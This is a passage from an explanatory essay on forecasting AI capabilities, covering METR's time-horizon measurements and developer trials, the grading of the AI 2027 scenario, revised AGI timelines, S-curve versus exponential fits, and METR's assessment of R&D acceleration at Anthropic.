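The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the exact slowdown is uncertain, but all the estimates were well outside that range. The developers were wrong even about work they had just finished. The tasks were a hard case for AI, though, because the developers knew their projects extremely well. AI had less to add, and they could easily spot its mistakes. A programmer working on unfamiliar code might have gained a lot from the same tools.

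METR started a second round in August 2025 with newer tools, more developers and over 800 tasks. It reported in February 2026 that AI had cut the time per task by about 18% for returning developers and 4% for new recruits. Neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought both probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

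A trial can miss a large benefit if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time on five of them and not change the rest. If she submits all ten, a large enough trial will show a saving of 25%. If she holds back the five that AI speeds up, it will show no saving. The lower pay METR offered in the second round may also have changed who took part.

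With the experiment running into trouble, forecasters have relied more on developers' own estimates of their speed-up. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate that AI doubled their coding speed. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, AI really made them about 1.3 times as fast. Nobody knows whether they did, since they use newer tools on different work.

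In the laboratory trial that Parry and colleagues studied, beginners with AI similarly did no better than those without it. In both trials, people with relevant expertise expected AI to help much more than it did. But both trials used AI models from 2025, and two are too few to establish a general rule.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario includes many dated predictions, some of them about revenue and practical use, which they have graded in public. Self-grading can be lenient, but they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet, so anyone can check the scores.

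Each grade is a "pace", which is the time the scenario allowed for a development divided by the time it actually took. A pace of 100% means that progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 50% means that it is half as fast. For example, the scenario had AI company valuations reaching $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that figure in October. Counting from the scenario's publication in early April, that took a little over six months instead of about two and a half, a pace of roughly 40%.

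AI Futures Project found that overall progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year for OpenAI against a forecast of $18 billion. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Most of the predictions about computing power were on pace.

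The overall figure depends on how one combines the results. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%. Counting all 15 predictions separately gave a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them were about computing power. The authors preferred the lower figures because they cared more about what AI could do with a given amount of computing power. That choice is some evidence that they did not grade themselves leniently.

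Two of the individual grades are also less clear than they look. For the 80% time horizon, the pace was 1.04 when measured against a central run of the authors' April 2025 model, but 0.66 against the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up software research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that it was so low mainly because the authors had revised their starting point. According to AI Futures Project, they now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed. METR's experts had also overestimated the benefit. The authors' correction made later progress look slower than it was.

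At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's distant dates are much too early. Its period of rapid change starts at the beginning of 2027, about 21 months after publication, and lasts until the end of that year, about 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the period would instead start at the end of 2027, 11 months late, and end in the middle of 2029, 18 months late. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay these dates by up to another year.

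The grades had improved by August 2026, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70% to 90%. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, used 75% in his own reasoning. These figures aren't exactly comparable with the earlier 65%, because the authors had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had lowered the first grade. They judged the section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, to have been very accurate. Their biggest numerical miss was on public attention to AI. The scenario had also described China's government bringing its AI companies together, which had not happened.

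Even a pace well below 100% doesn't show that the authors' actual forecasts were too early. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely year, but their median forecasts were later, so the scenario was always more likely to be too early than too late.

Warnings about fast progress often describe something that might happen without forecasting that it will. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5, which had just come out, had a horizon of about three hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The eight-hour horizon didn't happen, but Greenblatt had not forecast that it would.

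### How the authors revised their dates

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland thought artificial general intelligence was 50% likely to arrive. They now define it as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every mental task. Some older entries are reconstructed from forecasts of slightly different events. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported.

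| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's date had already moved much further before 2021. It was about 2070 in 2018 and about 2050 in early 2020. Between December 2022 and January 2026, his date moved later, from 2027 to the end of 2030, so the expected wait grew slightly, from about four and a half years to almost five. One would expect this pattern from a forecaster whose dates are too early.

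Part of the change in 2025 came from a better model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the authors' earlier model had, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR's trial had also persuaded Lifland to move his dates later.

In 2026, by contrast, the forecast dates moved earlier. In April Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his colleagues said that coding agents had improved faster than they expected and that revenue had kept growing quickly. In August they moved their forecasts slightly earlier again.

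The largest revision came in November, after METR published a report on research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of an effect this large by that month had been less than 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at 50%.

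Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo as writing, "It seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". He gave a more modest probability on 27 November, when he told Patel that the full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027" (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). If it hasn't happened by 2028, anyone who remembers only the first statement will call it a failed forecast, even though Kokotajlo gave that outcome almost an even chance.

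The new forecast may be hard to score because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development significantly. If governments or companies do slow it that much, a late arrival would not count against the forecast.

Others read the same evidence more cautiously. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of the revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for months. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, gave AI about a 20% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

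METR's report is also hard to check, because Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication. OpenAI used a similar measure on its own research later that month and found that its rate of progress had increased only slightly, according to Mother Jones.

Kokotajlo has revised his dates in both directions, so he isn't simply defending 2027. The revisions also show how sensitive his dates are to a few recent observations. In under three months, his expected wait for automated research fell from more than two years to about one.

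### Task lengths inside AI companies

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that forecasts based on tests are badly wrong about real work. He does not generally doubt exponential growth, and he predicted the fall in solar and battery prices well before most people noticed it, according to the introduction to Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. In November 2026, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared projected time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published on how often AI completed tasks of different lengths for their own staff.

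AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. He then estimated the same systems' results on METR's test from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In the past, the 80% time horizon had doubled with a rise of about five points on this index.

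| | 80% task length in real work | Ratio of projection to real work | Implied projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33 | About 9 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 | About 6 hours |

According to Naam, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100. He also found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or METR's trend implied.

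Some of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. It uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but an expert who already knows the project is often far quicker, by up to ten times according to an estimate Naam cites. Dividing by ten would leave a gap of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. Kwa and colleagues found a difference of 5 to 18 times for outside contractors, which would account for between a little under half and most of the gap, measured in doublings.

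Errors in the projections can't explain the whole gap, though the projections could be wrong, since nobody tested these systems directly in Naam's comparison. METR did test Mythos, and Naam gives its 80% horizon on METR's chart as 4 hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure for real work. The Forecasting Research Institute reported 3 hours and 6 minutes, which would still be about 12 times as long.

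Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would soon close even a large gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months. His argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that real task lengths are growing slowly, and the evidence for that covers only four months. On METR's trend, they would double only once in that time. As AI improves, researchers may also start giving it harder tasks of the same length, which would hold down the success rate and hide some of the improvement. Several years of data on a fixed mix of tasks would test the claim much better.

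The 80% figure is also an incomplete measure of usefulness. Mother Jones reports that many OpenAI employees use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day in their work. A researcher can start several attempts at a two-hour task, throw away the failures and still save time if she can quickly tell which attempt worked. Low reliability matters much more when checking takes as long as doing the work, or when one mistake does serious harm.

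In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania used Naam's chart to answer a critic who had argued from METR's time horizons and other test results that very capable AI was close. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that kind of direct inference, but they don't show that the test results are wrong. Naam grants that the results may be accurate for what they measure.

### Why success on tests doesn't carry over

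Tests leave out much of what makes work difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score every task, so none depends much on judgement. The tasks don't involve other agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and a single mistake does serious harm in only a few. Lee adds that people in real workplaces sometimes don't know what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

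METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its test in November 2026. In one, AI models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Progress on tasks with checkable answers, however, remained exponential. Companies can train AI on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, but this training is harder when success is vaguely defined or takes months to become clear.

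Reliability is another difficulty. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's best-known figures require a success rate of only 50%. If a job has ten steps that must all go right, a system that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will finish the job about 11% of the time. Even at 99% per step, it will fail about one job in ten. A forecaster who sees a system succeed on a test 80% of the time may think the work is nearly done, when most of the work needed to make a dependable product remains.

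In an essay on AI as Normal Technology, written in about 2022, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained why so many researchers overlook this. Engineers in most fields expect to spend five or ten years turning a successful prototype into a mass-market product, because unplanned situations keep coming up in the real world. Machine learning found its first big uses in advertising and recommendations, where a mistake does almost no harm. Researchers there got used to calling a problem solved once a system did well in the laboratory, but in medicine or driving a single failure can be catastrophic.

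Narayanan and Kapoor also blamed a belief that all learning problems are alike, so that the same methods can solve any new problem given enough examples. A researcher who believes this will expect success with images to carry over to very different problems, such as predicting crime, and will tend to underrate what professionals know. They compared her to an inventor of the typewriter who announces that it will make journalists obsolete. Hinton's forecast about radiologists fits this description well.

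Their account also suggests that some researchers may have overcorrected for past scepticism, just as forecasters are said to have overcorrected for early failures. For decades, neural network researchers heard that their methods could not do one thing or another, and then they proved the sceptics wrong. Many concluded that new doubts were equally uninformed, which might not have been true, and made bolder forecasts as a result. The history of AI can therefore make forecasters more cautious or bolder, depending on which part of it they lived through.

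Some parts of the essay have aged better than others. It described deep learning as working well in a limited set of domains, but general-purpose language models have since taken on a far wider range of tasks than that description implies, mostly without specialised methods for each. Customers have also paid for them faster than most forecasters expected. The essay's explanation works best for jobs where errors have serious consequences and someone must take responsibility for the result. It works less well for writing code or answering questions, where a user can check the output and try again.

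Forecasters who agree about test scores can therefore still disagree by decades about practical use. Epoch AI says a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize is that Mechanize treats benchmarks as a weaker sign of progress towards human-level AI. Their disagreement is about how much useful work a given score represents, so better forecasts of test scores won't resolve it.

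## Whether the trend will hold, slow or speed up

Forecasters who agree about how much useful work a test score represents can still disagree about whether scores will keep rising at the same rate. Past data often can't settle this, because growth that will soon level off looks almost the same as growth that won't.

### Why the early part of an S-curve looks exponential

An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Many epidemics follow one, because the virus runs out of people to infect. If t is time, an exponential and the S-curve that starts out alongside it are

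E(t) = K × e^(r(t − t₀))

S(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here r is the initial growth rate and K is the S-curve's ceiling. At time t₀, the turning point, the S-curve reaches half its ceiling and stops getting steeper. Dividing the second formula by the first gives S/E = 1 − S/K. So an S-curve at 1% of its ceiling is 1% below the exponential, and one at 10% is 10% below.

The table compares a time horizon that keeps doubling with one that has a ceiling of 1,000 hours.

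| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential | S-curve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 0.1% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 15.7 hours | 2% |
| 6 | 64 hours | 60 hours | 6% |
| 8 | 256 hours | 204 hours | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 hours | 506 hours | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 hours | 804 hours | 80% |

If a typical measurement could be wrong by a factor of two, a forecaster would struggle to tell the S-curve from the exponential before about the tenth doubling. By then the S-curve has reached its turning point and can double only once more.

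It is also hard to tell from early data how high the ceiling is. At 16 hours, S-curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 100,000 hours differ by less than 2%, although the first has about six doublings left and the second more than twelve. Anyone who expects either a ceiling soon or decades of continued growth therefore needs a reason other than the shape of the data so far.

### METR's doubling times

Even if growth stays exponential, its rate depends on the years chosen. In METR's table of January 2026, the time horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days from 2024 on. The next table applies both rates to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late November 2025. Its 50% time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

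| Years in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold | October 2028 |
| 2024 on | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The choice of years moves the date by 20 months, although both forecasts extend an exponential and start from the same measurement.

A trend fitted only to recent years is based on fewer models. METR suggested in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for that period, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*. An analyst who chooses a starting year after seeing the data can also mistake chance variation for a new trend. But if progress really did speed up in 2024, a fit that starts in 2019 includes years that are no longer relevant.

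Other measures also show a speed-up. The Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, according to the same post. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and checked whether the result depended on which models it included. These measures aren't independent, since they score mostly the same models, but they make it less likely that the speed-up comes from METR's choice of tasks.

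The first results of 2026 were above even the faster trend. Starting from Opus 4.5, the 207-day trend gives a horizon of about 6 hours for early February 2026, and the 89-day trend gives 8 to 9 hours. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* put the longest horizon at 12 hours soon afterwards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in the spring, when the faster trend gave 12 to 14.

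In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025), Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, argued for extending the trend. He compared people who conclude from AI's mistakes that it will never do a task well to people who thought a Covid-19 pandemic was a remote possibility while case numbers were still small. He expected AI to work on its own for an eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, and by METR's 50% measure it did so several months early. But meeting that measure may not mean that AI can do a day's work for an employer, judging by Naam's figures from inside AI companies.

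### Why METR can't measure longer horizons well

METR has warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. The reason lies in how it calculates them. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve for the chance p that the model completes a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The time horizon h is the task length at which the probability of success, p, is 50%, and β describes how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, compared with almost five hours at 50%. That implies a β of about 0.58, so p falls slowly and a small change in p moves the horizon a long way.

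Suppose a model with the same β completes five out of ten 16-hour tasks. Those tasks alone would put its horizon at 16 hours. Completing six would put it at 32 hours. METR's estimates also use shorter tasks, which makes them steadier, but shorter tasks help less once a model completes nearly all of them. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's range was already above 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of data.

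The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. These are expensive because someone has to build each one and find out how long a skilled person takes to do it. In March 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she doubted her colleagues at METR could create enough software tasks of the same kind to measure AI's true horizon. METR added longer tasks in November and still found exponential progress on checkable work.

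An unreliable measurement shifts a forecast date only slightly but makes it much harder to tell whether growth is slowing or speeding up. The answer depends on small differences between the latest measurements, which are the least reliable.

### An S-curve with its turning point in 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well as an exponential, and thought the trend might be about to flatten. They fitted the S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, by minimizing the average squared error. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

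METR had also considered an S-curve, but placed the turning point far in the future. The Pennsylvania researchers calculated an average squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They pointed out that this comparison isn't fair, because METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which minimizes a different kind of error.

A curve that is 20% off is wrong by 36 minutes for a model with a three-hour horizon, but by only 12 seconds for a model with a one-minute horizon. When the errors are squared, the first counts 32,400 times as much as the second. The S-curve therefore had to match the last few models closely but could be far off for the early ones, and a few recent models are a weak basis for locating a turning point.

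They also proposed a reason growth might slow. In a second model, a system's time horizon is the product of two abilities, each with its own S-curve. One comes from the basic language model and the other from reasoning, the training that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. Rapid improvement in reasoning keeps the product growing as the basic ability levels off. They proved that a product of such S-curves grows rapidly until the last turning point and then levels off. When they fitted the curves, the turning point was November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

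Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the paper first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" and notes that the next model broke away from the curve. The arithmetic also counts against the simple S-curve. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed turning point in June and had a horizon of about three hours. The fitted curve stays close to the data for recent models, so it must have been below three hours at the turning point. An S-curve can at most double after that point, so its ceiling must be below about six hours. METR's readings for 2026 were 12 and 16 hours. Even if the true horizon was only half the second reading, it was above the ceiling.

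It is less fair to treat the curve as a failed prediction, because Ge and colleagues wrote that they did not aim "to establish a rigorous forecast", but to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are. They also called continued exponential improvement plausible. The later models don't undermine their general point that the data available in early 2026 couldn't rule out a slowdown.

The later models don't clearly refute their second model either, because it put the last turning point in June 2026 and so allowed for rapid growth in the spring. If growth continues well beyond that, its defenders can say that a new breakthrough has started another S-curve. This makes the model hard to test, but it does show that forecasters have to judge how often such breakthroughs will come.

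### METR's study of Anthropic

The main evidence that progress is speeding up further is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led Kokotajlo and his colleagues to bring their dates forward. METR's researchers interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models.

METR based its published estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, comparing how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. A faster rise on such an index goes with a shorter doubling time for the time horizon. The table gives METR's figures, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and an earlier estimate from Anthropic.

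| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own estimate, without its newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but perhaps 1.3 or 3 |

The overall judgement covers a wide range of forecasts. Progress that would have taken 24 months at the old pace would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, 12 months at twice the pace and 8 months at three times the pace.

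The 95% interval allows for chance variation in the scores but not for the choice of method, which could reduce the speed-up almost to nothing. The baseline is one such choice, and METR acknowledged that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the speed-up isn't real, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

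The scores also cover only well-specified tasks. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report that METR thought the speed-up might not extend to "messy" work that is hard to define and grade.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI's help would have added about 80% of the old pace.

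Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures, estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, they could be consistent with a doubling in the overall speed of development. If AI made half the work of developing a model 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole process would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

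### What the redactions leave uncertain

Anthropic made cuts to METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

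Readers can check the published index scores but must trust METR on the rest. That calls for caution because METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, and Anthropic offered one of the researchers a job during the project. The researcher declined, and a colleague reviewed the work. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that the report "is missing too much".

There are also reasons to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, and it criticised the company at the same time. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's view that a public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration". The METR team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its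 own successors).

A more basic problem is that the data cover only one company over one year. OpenAI's smaller estimate for its own models and the figure of 1.4 for all developers suggest that the industry may have sped up much less. Forecasts about the world's best AI system can use the fastest company's trend, but only if that company's lead is real and not an effect of how it scores its models.

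### Whether the speed-up will continue

Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic's released models alone could be read as showing one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise steady progress, rather than continuing acceleration. The unreleased models make that reading harder to defend. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026, so the case for continuing acceleration depends heavily on a few months of scores from models that outsiders can't test.

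Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in the last year. If, for example, the pace doubled with every further two years' worth, the next two years' worth would take six months, the following two would take three months, and the two after that six weeks. However many doublings followed, they would all fit within a year.

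The result depends on the rule never changing, as with the other formulas that reach infinity on a fixed date, and here the rule comes from just one doubling of the pace. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project. Its researchers also heard that AI was still mainly assisting people and not yet making the most important contributions alone.

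### Solar power, aircraft and other technologies

Forecasters have often expected a trend to flatten long before it did. In the best-known case, the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* projected for years that the world's yearly additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on a chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra, compares this with the United Nations' repeated projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise.

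Assuming that growth will stop when it is in fact exponential quickly leads to large errors. Suppose the world adds 100 units of solar power this year and additions grow by 25% a year. Over the next five years it will add about 1,026 units, but a forecaster who expects additions to stay level will predict 500. If she then updates to the latest figure and again expects no growth, she will make the same mistake from a higher starting point.

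The agency can partly defend these projections because it presents them as scenarios that show where existing policies would lead, and governments kept introducing new policies that favoured solar power. But many people used the scenarios as forecasts, and those forecasts were too low year after year.

The aircraft speed record, by contrast, stopped rising after decades in which propellers gave way to jets and engineers pushed each type of engine towards its limits. The SR-71, an American reconnaissance plane, set the present record of about 3,500 kilometres an hour in 1976. Faster flight was physically possible, since a rocket plane launched from a bomber had flown about twice as fast in 1967. As Astral Codex Ten explains, nobody had enough economic reason to develop something better. Someone who extended the curve in 1976 would have been badly wrong, but might have avoided the error by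 asking who would pay for a faster aircraft.

Examples like these can support either side, so a larger sample is more useful. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested trend extrapolation on historical data for 53 technologies in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). For many past dates, they extended each technology's cost trend using only the earlier data, then compared the forecast with the actual cost. In their model, the logarithm of the cost, y, changes every year by a constant amount μ plus a random shock n:

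y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

A forecaster doesn't know μ and has to estimate it from the past. If she has m years of changes to work with, and the shocks are independent with standard deviation σ, the variance of her error τ years ahead is

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from her error in estimating the trend, which adds more to the forecast error the further she extends the trend. With seven years of data, her typical error is about 1.1σ one year ahead, 3.7σ seven years ahead and 6.5σ fourteen years ahead. Farmer and Lafond also allowed for shocks that are correlated from one year to the next. After they adjusted the errors for how far ahead each forecast looked and for each technology's volatility, the errors for very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution.

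This is evidence that a forecaster can extend a trend and estimate her likely error. It applies less directly to AI because Farmer and Lafond studied costs rather than abilities. People also tend to keep long records of technologies that succeeded, so the sample may contain too few trends that stopped early.

The formula does help with the choice between METR's two trends. If the growth rate has been constant throughout, a forecast five years ahead has a typical error about 40% larger when based on two years of data than when based on seven. But if the rate changed in 2024, a forecast based on the longer record would be too low by 2.3 doublings for every year ahead. The choice therefore depends much more on whether the rate changed than on the amount of data.

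### When to rely on the trend

Astral Codex Ten proposes that people who know nothing about what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning is that they probably aren't seeing it at a special moment, such as the very end. If they are equally likely to see it at any point in its life, and it has lasted a years so far, the chance that it lasts at least x more years is a/(a + x). Dating AI's trend from 2019 makes it seven years old, so the formula gives a 22% chance that it will end or change within two years.

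The answer again depends on the starting date. The faster trend that began in 2024 was about two years old in early 2026, so by the same rule it had a 50% chance of speeding up or slowing down within another two years. People also tend to notice a trend after it has produced dramatic results, so they don't really apply the rule at a random moment.

The rule is therefore a starting point, which several kinds of knowledge should override. A forecaster should expect a slowdown if something that drives the growth, such as money, is about to run out. If a company's largest training run cost $1 billion and the cost tripled every year, it would reach $81 billion in four years and $729 billion in six, more than almost any company could pay. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies also can't keep expanding their chip purchases at the present rate for more than a few years. Progress should then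 slow unless something else speeds up to compensate. *METR Time Horizons* also allows that AI might match people at most work before that happens, or that scores might reach their maximum without AI doing so.

Forecasters should also consider evidence of a new source of growth. If AI now does much of the work of improving AI, progress may be faster than in the past, even if companies buy chips no faster. Governments or companies could also decide to slow development. But a general belief that every exponential must end is not enough reason to depart from the trend, because it applies to every growing quantity and can't be used to predict when growth will end. Solar forecasters would have been more accurate without it.

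Extrapolation works best when the forecast period is short compared with the past record, the test still measures what it is supposed to, and the main inputs can keep growing. Forecasts of AI's performance on checkable tasks in 2027 roughly meet these conditions, although long time horizons are hard to measure. Forecasts for the early 2030s don't, because companies can't plausibly keep increasing their spending at the present rate for that long. Those forecasts need an explicit estimate of what AI research will contribute once spending growth slows.

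## What forecasters' own reasoning shows about the causes of error

A forecaster who distrusts AI hype and one who relies on two-year-old figures may give the same low forecast, so accuracy scores alone can't show why either was wrong. Their written reasons sometimes can, as can comparisons between groups of forecasters who know different things. The four main explanations for why forecasters expect AI progress later than it happens lead to different predictions.

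| Explanation | Who should err most | What they should write |
|---|---|---|
| Overcorrection for past hype | People who know the history of failed AI forecasts, especially veterans of the field | Earlier predictions failed, so this one needs a discount |
| Miscalculated growth | People who guess instead of calculating | A sound growth rate, with a final value too low for it |
| Reliance on base rates, the frequency of similar events in the past | Generalists who habitually start from base rates | Events like this are rare, or change like this is slow |
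| Outdated trend data | People who don't follow AI closely, or anyone in a fast year | A correct calculation from an old starting value or growth rate |

The causes can also combine. A forecaster who distrusts hype may choose the older and slower of two trends. The reasons forecasters give are imperfect evidence, because people don't always know why they settled on a number.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

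In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March, she expected the true figure to pass 100 hours on tasks like METR's. In Planned Obsolescence, she calculated what three trends would have implied from a starting point of 5 hours.

| Years used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
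|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| 2024 on | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

She did none of these calculations in January. She remembered the trend as "two doublings a year", which turns 5 hours into 20, and raised the result to 24 in case progress had sped up. She took the faster trend since 2024 seriously, but it hardly affected her number, and she mostly ignored the even faster rate of 2025. She now thinks her forecast would have been better if she had based it on the previous year instead of the previous seven years.

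Her diagnosis fits the outdated-data explanation. She compounded correctly, and she doesn't mention AI's past failures. Some of the relevant data didn't exist yet when she made her forecast. Two weeks later, METR published a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would have given a forecast of about 86 hours.

The remembered rule explains only part of Cotra's change of mind. It accounts for the move from 24 hours to 54, which takes 1.2 doublings. The move from 54 to 100, which takes another 0.9, came from new evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early February, and extending the 2025 rate from there gives roughly 100 hours by the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of its 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Her advice to rely on the latest year also benefits from hindsight,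 since the fastest trend always looks like the right choice after a fast year.

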